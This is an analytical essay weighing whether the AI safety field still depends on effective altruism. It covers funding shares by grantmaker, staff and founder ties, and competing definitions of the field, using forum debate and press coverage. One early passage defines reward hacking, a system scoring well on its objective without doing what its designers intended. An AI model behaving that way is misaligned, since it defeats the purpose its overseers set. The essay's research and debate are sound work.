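# Has the AI safety field become independent of effective altruism? The evidence on money, people, organizations and ideas

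## What independence from effective altruism would mean

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, named in 2011, whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. The AI safety field is the people and organizations working to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence through technical research, policy or training. Effective altruists paid for, staffed and promoted much of the field's early work. Governments, AI companies, newly rich donors and university researchers have since joined, and people disagree about whether the field still depends on the movement.

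The question became more politically important in 2026. US defense officials attacked EA by name that September, and the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism." Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describe such attacks as a way to discredit a much wider public worry about AI before it leads to legislation. How far an attack on EA is also an attack on AI safety depends on how much of AI safety belongs to EA, and that depends on what "belongs" means.

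### The movement, the field and the main funder

EA grew out of Giving What We Can, a pledge to give at least 10 percent of one's income to effective charities, which the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started in 2009. Seventeen people involved in setting up the Centre for Effective Altruism chose the name by vote in December 2011, according to *The Definition of Effective Altruism*. MacAskill and Pummer (2020), in *Effective Altruism*, define it as the project of using evidence and reason to find out how to do the most good, and trying to do it on that basis. On their account, people can be effective altruists to different degrees and without taking part in the EA community, which makes effective altruists hard to count.

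Many effective altruists are also longtermists, meaning they see improving the long-run future as a key moral priority. Human extinction would prevent that future, so even a small reduction in its probability can look enormously valuable. MacAskill and Pummer explain this reasoning with an estimate that Earth alone could host some 10 million billion people over the next billion years, but they add that EA itself does not presuppose the conclusion. The rationalist community is separate from EA but shares many members with it. It is older than EA, formed around the website LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and cares about reasoning well and about AI risk.

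Concern about AI came before the large grants. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who both saw superhuman AI as a threat to human existence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) then turned this concern into five research problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted. Roytburg and Miller think EA heavily influenced the field's course.

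Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that its AI safety work began in 2015 and "jumpstarted the field," and that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion to all causes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the EA community among the areas this money has supported.

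A second large source of EA money appeared in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, financed a grantmaker called the FTX Future Fund. FTX collapsed that November and the fund stopped paying grants. The collapse is the closest thing there has been to an experiment in withdrawing EA money, but it was incomplete because only one donor was lost and Open Philanthropy kept making grants.

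### Five ties and three questions

Someone who calls AI safety "an EA field" may be talking about its money, its staff, its organizations, its ideas, or whether its members call themselves effective altruists. For each of these, we can ask where it came from (origin), what would stop if EA support ended (present dependence), and who decides what gets done (control).

| Tie | Origin | Present dependence | Control |
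|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Who paid for the first projects? | Which budgets would nobody else replace? | Who picks the grantees and sets conditions? |
| Staff | Which groups first drew people in? | Which posts would stay empty? | Who selects trainees and hires? |
| Organizations | Who founded them? | Which would close or shrink? | Who sits on the board and appoints the director? |
| Ideas | Who first framed the problem? | Which lines of work have no other backers? | Who sets agendas and judges results? |
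| Self-identification | Who joined the field as an effective altruist? | Who would leave the field on leaving the movement? | Do EA commitments settle what people work on? |

Universities show that the columns can differ widely for a single institution. Presbyterians founded the College of New Jersey, now Princeton University, in 1746, but no church pays its bills or appoints its trustees today. Another university could live on tuition fees while a religious order still filled seats on its board, so that the order kept some control after the university had stopped depending on it.

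Coefficient Giving's history is a similar case. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it started inside the GiveWell partnership and became an independent organization in June 2017. The two now have separate money, staff and governing bodies (GiveWell 2017). Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have helped pay GiveWell's operating expenses, up to a cap of 20 percent that deliberately limits GiveWell's dependence. The support therefore runs from the newer organization to the one that helped create it, the opposite of what their origins would suggest.

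Effective altruists have argued over the same distinction. In the comments on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, a post on the movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, one reader contrasts AI safety, which "grew up inside EA," with global health and animal welfare, which existed before the movement and without it. The same reader compares EA to a university that people leave once they have learned what they came for, and expects AI safety to form its own ecosystem in time. Another reader roughly illustrates independence with figures from global health, where EA sources spent about $400 million in 2021, under 1 percent of the nearly $70 billion in development assistance for health. If EA money vanished, the field would carry on, although particular charities might not.

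Individual AI safety organizations can be much more exposed than that. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The grant is evidence that Redwood currently depends on Coefficient Giving, but only weak evidence that Coefficient Giving controls its work, because a funder that gives that much might never comment on the work or might require its approval for every project. A funder does exercise some control by choosing whom to back, and it can also help start new initiatives. *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for founders to launch AI safety initiatives, counts as an EA-linked origin as much as the grants of 2015 do, so such origins are still accumulating.

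The people who own the money also share control over it with the people who advise on it. For most of its history, Open Philanthropy worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures," according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Tuna and Moskovitz supplied the funds, and a professional staff found and assessed the grants. If either the funders or the staff changed their minds, they could redirect the field's largest philanthropic budget.

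Staff ties between AI safety and EA are easy to misread because people move in both directions. One commenter on the EA Forum post described meeting someone at a 2023 EA conference in London who had already finished an AI safety fellowship, and who hadn't known the conference would cover AI safety until somebody suggested going. A survey of attendees would record this person's tie to EA without showing that they came to EA through AI safety.

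Ideas differ from money in that nobody can withdraw a published argument. If every EA donor left tomorrow, the concept of reward hacking would remain in the textbooks, but work could stop on lines of research that no company or university department wants to pursue. Identifying with EA is also distinct from accepting its ideas. MacAskill and Pummer expect that many people fit their definition without knowing of the movement or wanting to join it. A commenter on the forum post says that many "EA" AI safety people do not accept EA principles such as neutrality between causes, and simply worry about a near-term threat to human survival.

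Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that EA has grown too close to AI companies. On that view, EA's own independence is in doubt, and a safety field that took no EA money could still depend on the companies.

### Strict and broad rules for an EA link

Counts of EA-linked organizations commonly use one of two definitions. Under the strict definition, an organization is EA-linked if the people or bodies that run it or mainly fund it say they are committed to effective altruism or began as EA projects. The broad definition also includes any organization whose founders, advisers or main donors come from EA or rationalist networks.

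Harrow, an invented nonprofit, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its director once spent two years at an EA careers charity but does not call herself an effective altruist. Of its $10 million budget, $5 million comes from government contracts, $3 million from Coefficient Giving and $2 million from a software entrepreneur with no EA history. Under the broad rule, Harrow is EA-linked because of the director's old job. Under the strict rule it is not, because neither its leadership nor most of its money qualifies. If the government contracts lapsed, Coefficient Giving's $3 million would make up 60 percent of a $5 million budget, and Harrow would become EA-linked under the strict rule, even though its director, its methods and the amount it received from EA funders had not changed.

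The strict verdict on Harrow also depends on counting Coefficient Giving as EA-linked. Because Coefficient Giving is so large, this coding decision affects the totals more than any other. The case for counting it is stronger than the case against. It grew out of GiveWell, which MacAskill and Pummer treat as part of how the EA community compares charities, it has funded the movement, and it still picks causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. It also states that its mission and core principles are unchanged, and a new name does not by itself make its grantees more independent of EA. The case against is that neither of its announcements of the new name uses the words "effective altruism," and that it presents itself as an adviser to many donors. It directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, mostly for causes outside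 AI.

*INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), an article in the student-run *Stanford Review*, shows how far the broad rule can be stretched. It examines an open letter of July 2026 in which 1,300 employees of American AI companies called on the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two nonprofits gave the letter organizational support, and Wang connects both to EA through their leaders' past jobs, a forum account, political donations and the nonprofits' own funders. For example, one leader had worked for a philanthropic adviser that had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. These links may well be real, but they do not establish who conceived the letter, let alone why 1,300 people signed it. EA donors funded the field early and generously, so almost anyone who has worked in it for long has some such link, and the broad rule comes close to measuring only how long a person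 has been there.

Shultz (2026) stretches the term further in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, sorting Anthropic's newly rich employees into open effective altruists, others "hiding in plain sight," and the merely curious. Once silence counts as concealment, no evidence could show that a person is outside the movement. People's public statements about themselves and the roles they demonstrably hold are safer evidence.

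The strict rule has the opposite problem, because it can undercount EA's presence. MacAskill and Pummer remark that most effective altruists would leave the movement if they thought membership got in the way of doing good, and would carry on less openly. Some may have that reason now that a government is attacking EA. A strict count could therefore fall while the same people kept making the same decisions for the same reasons. Strict figures are best read as a lower bound on EA's presence and broad figures as an upper bound, and neither measures how much control EA has.

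### Where the field ends

EA's share of the field also depends on what counts as AI safety, and researchers disagree about that. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes two conceptions. Under the Safety Conception, the field consists of research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, so it includes work on biased algorithms and privacy. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field is exclusively or primarily about catastrophic harm from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the first. They also find that AI safety researchers often endorse it when asked for a definition but treat work on bias or misinformation as marginal in practice. This inconsistency makes it easy to switch between the two conceptions, calling the field diverse under the broad one and EA-dominated under the narrow one.

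EA's share of the field depends partly on whether AI ethics counts as part of AI safety. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve machine learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Using keywords, they classified 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. If EA-linked organizations had supported a hypothetical 600 of the pure safety papers and none of the others, their share would be 21 percent of the pure safety papers and 9 percent of the whole set.

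Some definitions of the field are broader. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project, counts whatever subject experts would consider highly relevant to AI safety. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that this breadth drew both criticism and praise. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles from American organizations for 2019 to 2024, or 21 percent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. Carnegie Mellon University published the most, followed by Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, has 93 articles. A definition this broad almost guarantees that EA will look tiny.

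The boundaries of the field also depend on which publications are counted. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, found by searching for AI terms together with words beginning "safe," "robust" or "align." The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabeled training data. The review is good evidence that much safety research has no particular connection to existential risk. But it cannot show how large the EA-influenced part is, because it left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that some communities have much of their discussion.

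People also disagree about whether to count company teams as part of the field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, an EA Forum post that estimates the field's workforce, counted Google DeepMind among the non-technical groups but not Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. One reader asked why, and could see a case for including all of them or none. The choice can change the total by hundreds of salaries.

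The narrower field, work on severe harm from advanced AI, is the better test of independence from EA. Hardly anyone suspects effective altruists of having funded Bosch's robustness research, so counting it would lower EA's share of the field without shedding light on the part in dispute. The narrow field is also something of a social unit. Roytburg and Miller found that 83 percent of co-authorship links joined researchers in the same category. But the boundary is not sharp, since 51 percent of authors with at least two papers fell into the mixed group.

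### How a share can fall while the amount rises

EA-linked bodies' share of a total falls whenever the total grows faster than the amount they account for, even if that amount is growing quickly.

This has happened with conference papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 on, then checked the safety papers for backing from a list of safety organizations and funders. In 2019, 5 of 9 safety papers (56 percent) had such backing. In 2026, 150 of 954 did (16 percent). The number of safety papers with this backing grew thirtyfold, while the number without it grew from 4 to 804.

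These figures illustrate the arithmetic but do not measure EA's own share, because the list includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, as well as EA-linked funders. The 2019 base is only nine papers, and the search probably missed about a tenth of the affiliations.

The same data can support a claim of growing independence, because the share fell from 56 to 16 percent, or of growing dependence, because the loss of every listed body would have removed 5 papers in 2019 and might remove 150 now. How many of the 150 would disappear depends on whether other employers and donors stepped in, which the share doesn't measure. A funder that provides a fifth of a field's budget may be indispensable if it alone pays for work that companies and governments avoid, while one that provides three-fifths may be replaceable if other donors would support the same people.

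## Four answers to whether the field is independent

Effective altruists disagree about how much AI safety still needs their movement. Arden Koehler (2025), in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, argued that it needs EA a great deal. Koehler runs the web program at 80,000 Hours, an EA careers charity that now concentrates on AI, and wrote the piece as a memo for an EA planning meeting. Koehler argued that nobody yet has a settled plan for making advanced AI go well, and that AI will raise moral questions that common sense cannot answer. Koehler concluded that the work needs people who keep rethinking their priorities and reason openly about right and wrong, and that EA produces such people.

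That is a recommendation, but Koehler and the people who commented on the memo had to describe the present field to argue about it, and their descriptions conflict. Some think the field is still substantially EA, while others think it has outgrown the movement. Writers elsewhere suggest that the field has dropped the EA label but kept EA's money, or that much of it was never part of EA.

### The field is still substantially EA

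Caleb Parikh, commenting on Koehler's memo, wrote that almost all the "top-tier positive contributors" to shaping advanced AI seem to hold EA-type values. These values are altruism, impartiality, a willingness to take weird ideas seriously, and scope sensitivity (caring about a problem in proportion to how many it affects). Parikh lists well-known safety researchers and acknowledges that some of them would not call themselves effective altruists, but thinks this doesn't matter because the values are common in EA and rare among AI researchers, elites and the general public. Parikh also acknowledges knowing many effective altruists, which may bias the sample.

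Eli Rose, who funded both AI safety and EA capacity-building at Open Philanthropy, argued more specifically in the same thread that effective altruists are "still person-for-person outperforming," for instance at founding new research agendas, and expects this to continue at least in the medium term. Rose accepts that the field is much larger and better developed than in 2020, when Rose started and EA seemed necessary just to get people thinking about catastrophic risks from AI. If Rose is right that effective altruists outperform, headcounts are misleading, because newcomers with no interest in EA could fill most of the jobs while the field still relied on a small group of effective altruists for new directions.

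Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, has a similar impression of the field's leaders. When he asks the people he most admires how they got into this work, they usually say they wanted to do good, read the philosopher Peter Singer and old 80,000 Hours material, and built their own view of the world from there. The people he admires are not a random sample, and he wrote this while hiring a co-founder for a project to revive EA communities. Still, a survey of job titles or labels would miss the motives he describes.

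Critics of EA reach the same answer by pointing to Anthropic, the AI company whose share sale in November 2026 made many of its employees rich. In *Effective Altruism’s big payday*, Stock (2026) writes that being an effective altruist is "not compulsory at Anthropic — but it probably helps." She cites a former employee who recalls an interviewer asking whether he would commit much of his equity to charity. He could not tell whether the job offer depended on his answer. If such questions affect hiring, the company selects for an EA-style commitment without anyone mentioning EA, but one former employee's uncertain account is weak evidence that they do.

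Shultz questions the founders' denials. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2023 that he did not consider himself an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it." His sister and co-founder Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she did not identify with the terminology and thought it a bit outdated. Shultz counters with a 2010 post about choosing a charity that Dario Amodei wrote for GiveWell's blog, and with Daniela Amodei's 2017 wedding website, which said that she and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, were "both excited about effective altruism." These records show an earlier attachment, but the founders may have changed their minds since. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, makes the same inference from past to present more bluntly, calling Anthropic "basically an EA organization" because Dario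 Amodei was among the first effective altruists.

Academic work better explains how EA might keep its influence without a visible label. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues of the safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close-knit networks with a shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Such a group can decide which newcomers and results to take seriously without employing anyone. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, who compared EA's work on tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, also found ambitions to direct how knowledge is produced, though they call those ambitions "various and contested."

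### Whether the evidence for EA's importance is circular

Parikh's claim depends on who decides which work is top-tier. The commenter titotal objected that the people building advanced AI at the leading companies are the ones who really shape it, and that "almost all" of them could not be said to hold EA values. Parikh replied that the claim was about people working to make AI go well, and that those with the most responsibility in the areas Parikh rates highest have values "much more EA like than would naively be expected."

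Another commenter, David T, questioned the expectation. If "top-tier" means research institutes devoted to preventing an AI catastrophe, David T argued, we should expect nearly everyone there to be sympathetic to EA, because these are small niches that EA organizations steer people toward on the assumption that they matter most. Anyone with a broader interest in AI can find better-paid work where no interviewer will ask about their values. If "top-tier" means having influence over how companies build AI, effective altruists are much scarcer. David T suspects that they are also much scarcer in research on cultural bias or the job market, and adds that it is no coincidence that EA organizations rank those subjects low.

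This is a serious problem for Parikh's inference, because when the same community picks the priorities, recruits for them and grades the results, finding its members at the top is weak evidence that their values lead to better work. Parikh's list includes people with conflicting agendas, so it isn't just a list of personal favorites, but they share the concern that put them on it. Rose's claim is easier to defend because it compares effective altruists with other people inside the field. One could test it by checking who started the research agendas that companies, governments and universities later adopted.

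If David T is right that EA organizations have to steer people into jobs that others pass up for better pay, then those jobs depend on EA for their staff. The objection weakens the claim that EA values produce the best safety work. It does much less to weaken the claim that some safety work would go undone without EA, which is the claim that determines whether the field is independent.

The definition of the field could also make the reasoning circular, since effective altruists helped make severe harm from AI a priority. Defining the field by subject, not by quality, limits the problem. A government tester or company engineer who works on severe harm then counts as part of the field, whatever Parikh or anyone else thinks of the work.

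### The field has outgrown EA

Koehler's memo argues in favor of EA, but it also gives a good description of a field that manages without it. Koehler compares EA with an AI safety community "distinct from EA / rationalism," made up of alignment researchers at universities and AI companies, and governance networks. As Koehler understands it, this community prefers professional, concrete action to frequently rethinking things from first principles. Its members want sensible measures adopted and would rather present them as common sense than as philosophy. Koehler considers this a weakness, though people who want AI safety to be a normal profession would see it as success.

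An anonymous participant at the same meeting said that people "don't currently need EA as a crux to work on AI safety," a crux being a belief on which the decision depends. Early on, only unusual people saw AI as a danger, but now the danger is widely discussed and an ordinary recruit needs no special philosophy to take it seriously. The participant thought this would hold only for "an extremely narrow range of time," because people will soon face enormous questions about what kind of future to create. The participant therefore saw recruitment as independent of EA today but expected the need for EA to return.

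In Reardon's account, as EA attracted large sums and settled on AI as its main concern, its organizations needed competent people who did not share its customs. They offered decent salaries and offices, and stopped treating "no pledges, no veganism, no evidential decision theory" as a problem in the people they hired. The collapse of FTX then turned this experiment into a refuge. Reardon describes the result as a clean, professional AI safety "field" as opposed to an EA "community." *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* had proposed something similar, suggesting that AI safety should grow within the machine learning world while EA grew in other causes.

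Academics say the field has broadened, but they don't call it independent. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies how AI models work internally, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" and that "Academia is not hurting for students." David Krueger, an AI professor, says in the same article that most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe" until quite recently. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that scholars criticized AI safety's ties to EA for shutting out other voices, and that the field has since expanded to include technical AI governance and system safety, which looks at the whole setting in which a technology operates. Williams wants more than a broader field and calls for "humanists to take the lead," which suggests that effective altruists lead it now.

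The strongest version of this answer requires only that a person could train for the field, find a job and build a reputation there if EA did not exist. Its weakness is that Koehler and the anonymous participant mostly discuss what recruits believe, and a student who has never heard of Peter Singer may still learn the subject in a program that EA donors pay for.

### The answer differs by tie

That student is the typical case for people who think the field has separated from EA only in some respects. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once identified as effective altruists and now identify solely as working on AI safety. Organizations founded by effective altruists have been moderating their message to gain conventional credibility, and university groups have been converting from EA to AI safety. The post illustrates the change with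 a partly fictional retreat held by a local EA group that has taken a neutral name. Few attendees are vegetarian, and they react to a talk on earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) as people unfamiliar with EA would.

The answer looks different for funding. Transformer reports that federal agencies have little interest in funding alignment research, so nonprofits turn to donors who very often have strong ties to EA. It also says that a close-knit group of EA-aligned donors funds many of the programs that train researchers, and concludes that the EA community "dominates the AI safety ecosystem." Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it sees this funding up close but also has a stake in it.

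Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism*, a hostile essay, also separates the name from the substance. It argues that although scandals led many effective altruists to renounce the name, "the ideas endure," and so does the grantmaking. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* finds a similar gap at Anthropic, where the Amodeis have distanced themselves from EA but Karnofsky, who co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, works.

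An organization can stop using the effective altruism label long before it stops depending on the movement's money. Dropping the name is quick and may help it hire and make allies, but replacing its largest donor could take years, and there may be no one else willing to fund the work.

Staff ties to effective altruism may also vary by employer. Ben West, another commenter on Koehler's memo, was answering Holly Elmore, who had called EA AI safety "a talent program for Anthropic." His impression was that effective altruists were a minority on the trust and safety teams of leading AI companies but a large majority on the least glamorous safety projects he had worked on. Elmore replied that EA's training still mostly leads people to the companies. Both could be right, since EA could supply many of a company's safety staff without effective altruists being a majority on any one team. If so, a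 survey of the whole field would average together workplaces that have little in common.

### Much of the field was never EA's

The remaining answer is that AI safety did not originate in EA, which was only one of its patrons, so it makes little sense to ask when the field became independent. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about dangerous AI well before EA had a name; Transformer dates Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips to 2003. Stuart Russell, an established computer scientist, later founded a center for the subject at the University of California, Berkeley. *Studying People to Study AI* identifies even older predecessors, including safety engineering, which studies how accidents happen in complex systems, and the ethics of technology.

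*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a LessWrong project that assembled a timeline of documented events from 2005 to mid-2026, also argues that the record of contributors, funding and publications contradicts the familiar account of the field's origins, in which a few philosophers raised the alarm and researchers followed once large language models arrived. Money and research attention rarely move together, and one tends to trail the other by years. Where the attention came first, donors can hardly have created it, though they may have decided whether it lasted.

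Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, would call all this a quibble. He uses "EA formation" for a complex that includes philanthropy, rationalism, longtermism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry. He thinks membership matters less than whether a shared set of ideas and methods has formed a person, and that arguments about who belongs quickly become "scholastic." His term is useful for criticizing a style of reasoning common to these groups. But it cannot be used to settle who depends on whom, because it includes rationalists in EA by definition, even though Rao dates their community to a blog from around 2006. Koehler, who writes from inside EA, treats rationalists as a separate group, arguing that they care more about reasoning and accurate models of the world than about doing good.

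However, a field that began separately from EA may still have come to depend on it. *Studying People to Study AI* dates the field's formal development to the mid-2010s, when EA already existed and its largest funder was starting work on AI. Even if every claim about Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell is true, the field might now struggle without EA money.

### What each answer predicts

| Answer | Money | Staff | Organizations | Ideas |
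|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still substantially EA | Few others would pay for the work that EA donors support | Effective altruists, or people with their values, keep filling the senior posts | People from EA go on founding and directing the main nonprofits | Effective altruists start most of the influential new agendas |
| Outgrown EA | Other payers could cover most of the work | Most recruits, and in time most leaders, arrive by other routes | Major new bodies start without EA founders or grants | Universities, companies and governments start agendas and judge the results |
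| Differs by tie | EA donors remain hard to replace | Fewer people use the label, with large differences between employers | Names and missions change while the main funders stay | Ideas spread freely, but unprofitable lines of work still need EA money |
| Never EA's | EA money reached projects that were already under way | Many pioneers came through rationalist writing or university research | Some central institutions began before EA or apart from it | The main concepts appeared before EA or outside it |

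The bottom row is almost entirely about origins, so it can be true together with any of the others. The two answers that directly conflict are "still substantially EA" and "outgrown EA," and they conflict most over whether other funders would replace EA money. If a large EA donor withdrew and other funders supported its grantees, that would count heavily for the view that the field has outgrown EA. If the projects closed, that would count against it, however many people the field employed elsewhere. The two answers also disagree about where leaders come from and who starts new lines of research, and evidence can settle both questions at least roughly.

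Other disagreements are about definitions, so they would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. A university researcher might care about the scale of a problem and take strange ideas seriously, but never have attended an EA event or taken an EA grant. By Parikh's test of values she is an effective altruist, even if she doesn't call herself one, while Koehler would probably place her in the separate professional community. Whether rationalists are part of EA also depends on definitions, as does whether an AI company's engineers belong to the safety field.

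Two anonymous participants quoted in Koehler's memo disagreed about whether EA gives people the values that Parikh counts or merely gathers people who already have them, which is partly a factual question and not only a matter of definition. One thought that teaching EA concepts achieves little except with a "proto-EA," and that the benefits come from finding such people and connecting them. The other thought that outreach often strengthens these tendencies or spreads the concepts more widely. If EA mostly finds people, another network could in principle find them too, and a field full of people with EA-type values might need the movement much less than Parikh's list suggests.

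## How much philanthropic money comes from effective altruist funders

Under the strict rule, EA-linked funders supplied about 88 percent of philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2025 and will probably supply about 70 percent in 2026. Both figures are based on the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the funding platform Manifund's digest of thirteen grantmakers, last updated on November 1, 2026. They exclude government budgets and the AI companies' own safety teams. The 2026 figure is a forecast, and most of the fall in share is due to one donor, the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November. EA-linked funders' giving is still forecast to more than double, from $500 million to $1.3 billion.

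### From the first grants to the FTX collapse

When Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, took up AI safety in 2015, few other philanthropists were interested. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the funder was so unsure what would help that it paid for academic research, new policy institutions and training, and backed grantees who disagreed with one another about the risks.

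The main grantmakers' public databases record about $1 million for AI safety in 2015, $7 million in 2016, $43 million in 2017, $4 million in 2018 and $64 million in 2019. Open Philanthropy provided most of this. The totals vary widely because it often made large multi-year grants. For example, an $11 million grant to Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley in 2021 covered five years.

Gifts from individuals are harder to fit into such a series. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. That was about eight times what the databases record for that year. In 2021 FLI received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, more than all thirteen grantmakers in Manifund's digest gave in 2025. Counting that gift in the year it arrived would cut the established grantmakers' share of the 2021 total to roughly an eighth. It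 makes little difference if it is counted as FLI pays it out, at least in 2025, when FLI's grants came to $7 million.

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and made an estimated $32 million in AI safety grants by August, including $5 million to the nonprofit Ought. That was about 27 percent of the roughly $119 million recorded in the databases for 2022, a total as large as that for 2015 to 2019 combined.

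Leaving out the Future Fund changes the EA-linked share much less than it changes the total, because the fund was itself EA-linked. The main grantmaker outside the strict group was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances. SFF gave AI safety roughly $23 million from 2019 to 2022. If it gave a quarter of that in 2022, the strict group's share that year was about 95 percent with the Future Fund and 93 percent without it. If it gave all of it in 2022, the shares were about 81 and 73 percent.

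The fund's collapse "left a sizable funding gap," according to Open Philanthropy's annual review, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024). Open Philanthropy was poorly placed to fill it because its available assets had fallen by half and then recovered only half of the loss. The field's two largest EA donors had both made their money in technology and lost wealth in the same period.

### 2023 and 2024

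In 2023 Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety and SFF about $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grantmaker that the Centre for Effective Altruism started, gave AI safety about $4.3 million of its $6.7 million in grants. The total was about $80 million, and the strict share, which leaves out SFF, was 63 percent. SFF gave more that year than in the previous four combined, so it may have filled part of the gap that FTX left. But the total was slightly below what funders other than FTX had given in 2022, which suggests that nobody quickly replaced all of FTX's funding.

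The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has published better figures for 2024. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding that year, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). SFF gave $41 million, though not all of it to AI, and the LTFF gave $5 million to $6 million. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $30 million, judging by a staff member's remark that its 2025 figure of over $60 million was more than double the 2024 figure. The total is about $245 million, and the strict share is 83 percent.

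Much of the apparent rise from 63 to 83 percent probably comes from counting different kinds of grants in each year. The $168 million includes training programs and other fieldbuilding, which the $46 million for 2023 may largely leave out. Coefficient's technical AI safety grants alone came to $46 million in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Using that figure instead of the $168 million lowers the strict share for 2024 to 67 percent.

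The 2024 total could also be far too low. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts philanthropy for climate risk at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023 and estimates that this was about twenty times what AI safety received in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, of which Coefficient's $168 million would be 22 to 37 percent. Coefficient does not break the estimate down, and the known grantmakers do not account for the unexplained $200 million to $500 million. Either some large donors are missing from public records or Coefficient defined the field more broadly. The 2024 share is therefore much less certain than the 2025 share.

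### Classifying the thirteen funders

Manifund's digest lists each funder's donations in 2025 and expected donations in 2026. For funders that also support other causes, it counts only donations to AI safety. The last column below applies the strict and broad rules.

| Funder | 2025 ($m) | Expected 2026 ($m) | EA link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Strict |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Strict |
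| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Strict |
| LTFF, then Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Strict |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Broad only |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Broad only |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Broad only |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | Broad only |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Broad only |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Broad only |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Neither |
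| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Neither |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | 10 | Neither |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

The strict group gave $500.2 million (409 + 60 + 30 + 1.2) of the $566.2 million total for 2025, or 88.3 percent. The broad-only group gave $56 million (9.9 percent), and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, gave the remaining $10 million (1.8 percent). For 2026, the strict group is expected to give $1,304 million (1,000 + 200 + 100 + 4) of the $1,852 million total, or 70.4 percent. The broad-only group is expected to give $268 million (14.5 percent), and the funders that fit neither rule $280 million (15.1 percent). Coefficient alone gave 72 percent of the 2025 total and is expected to give 54 percent of the 2026 total.

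An interview with Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, strengthens the case for putting Coefficient in the strict group. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said that EA's goal of using reason and evidence to help others as much as possible was "pretty core" to Coefficient's work, and that Coefficient funds much of EA's infrastructure. He also said that the EA label "has a lot of baggage" and that many of his staff come from outside the EA world.

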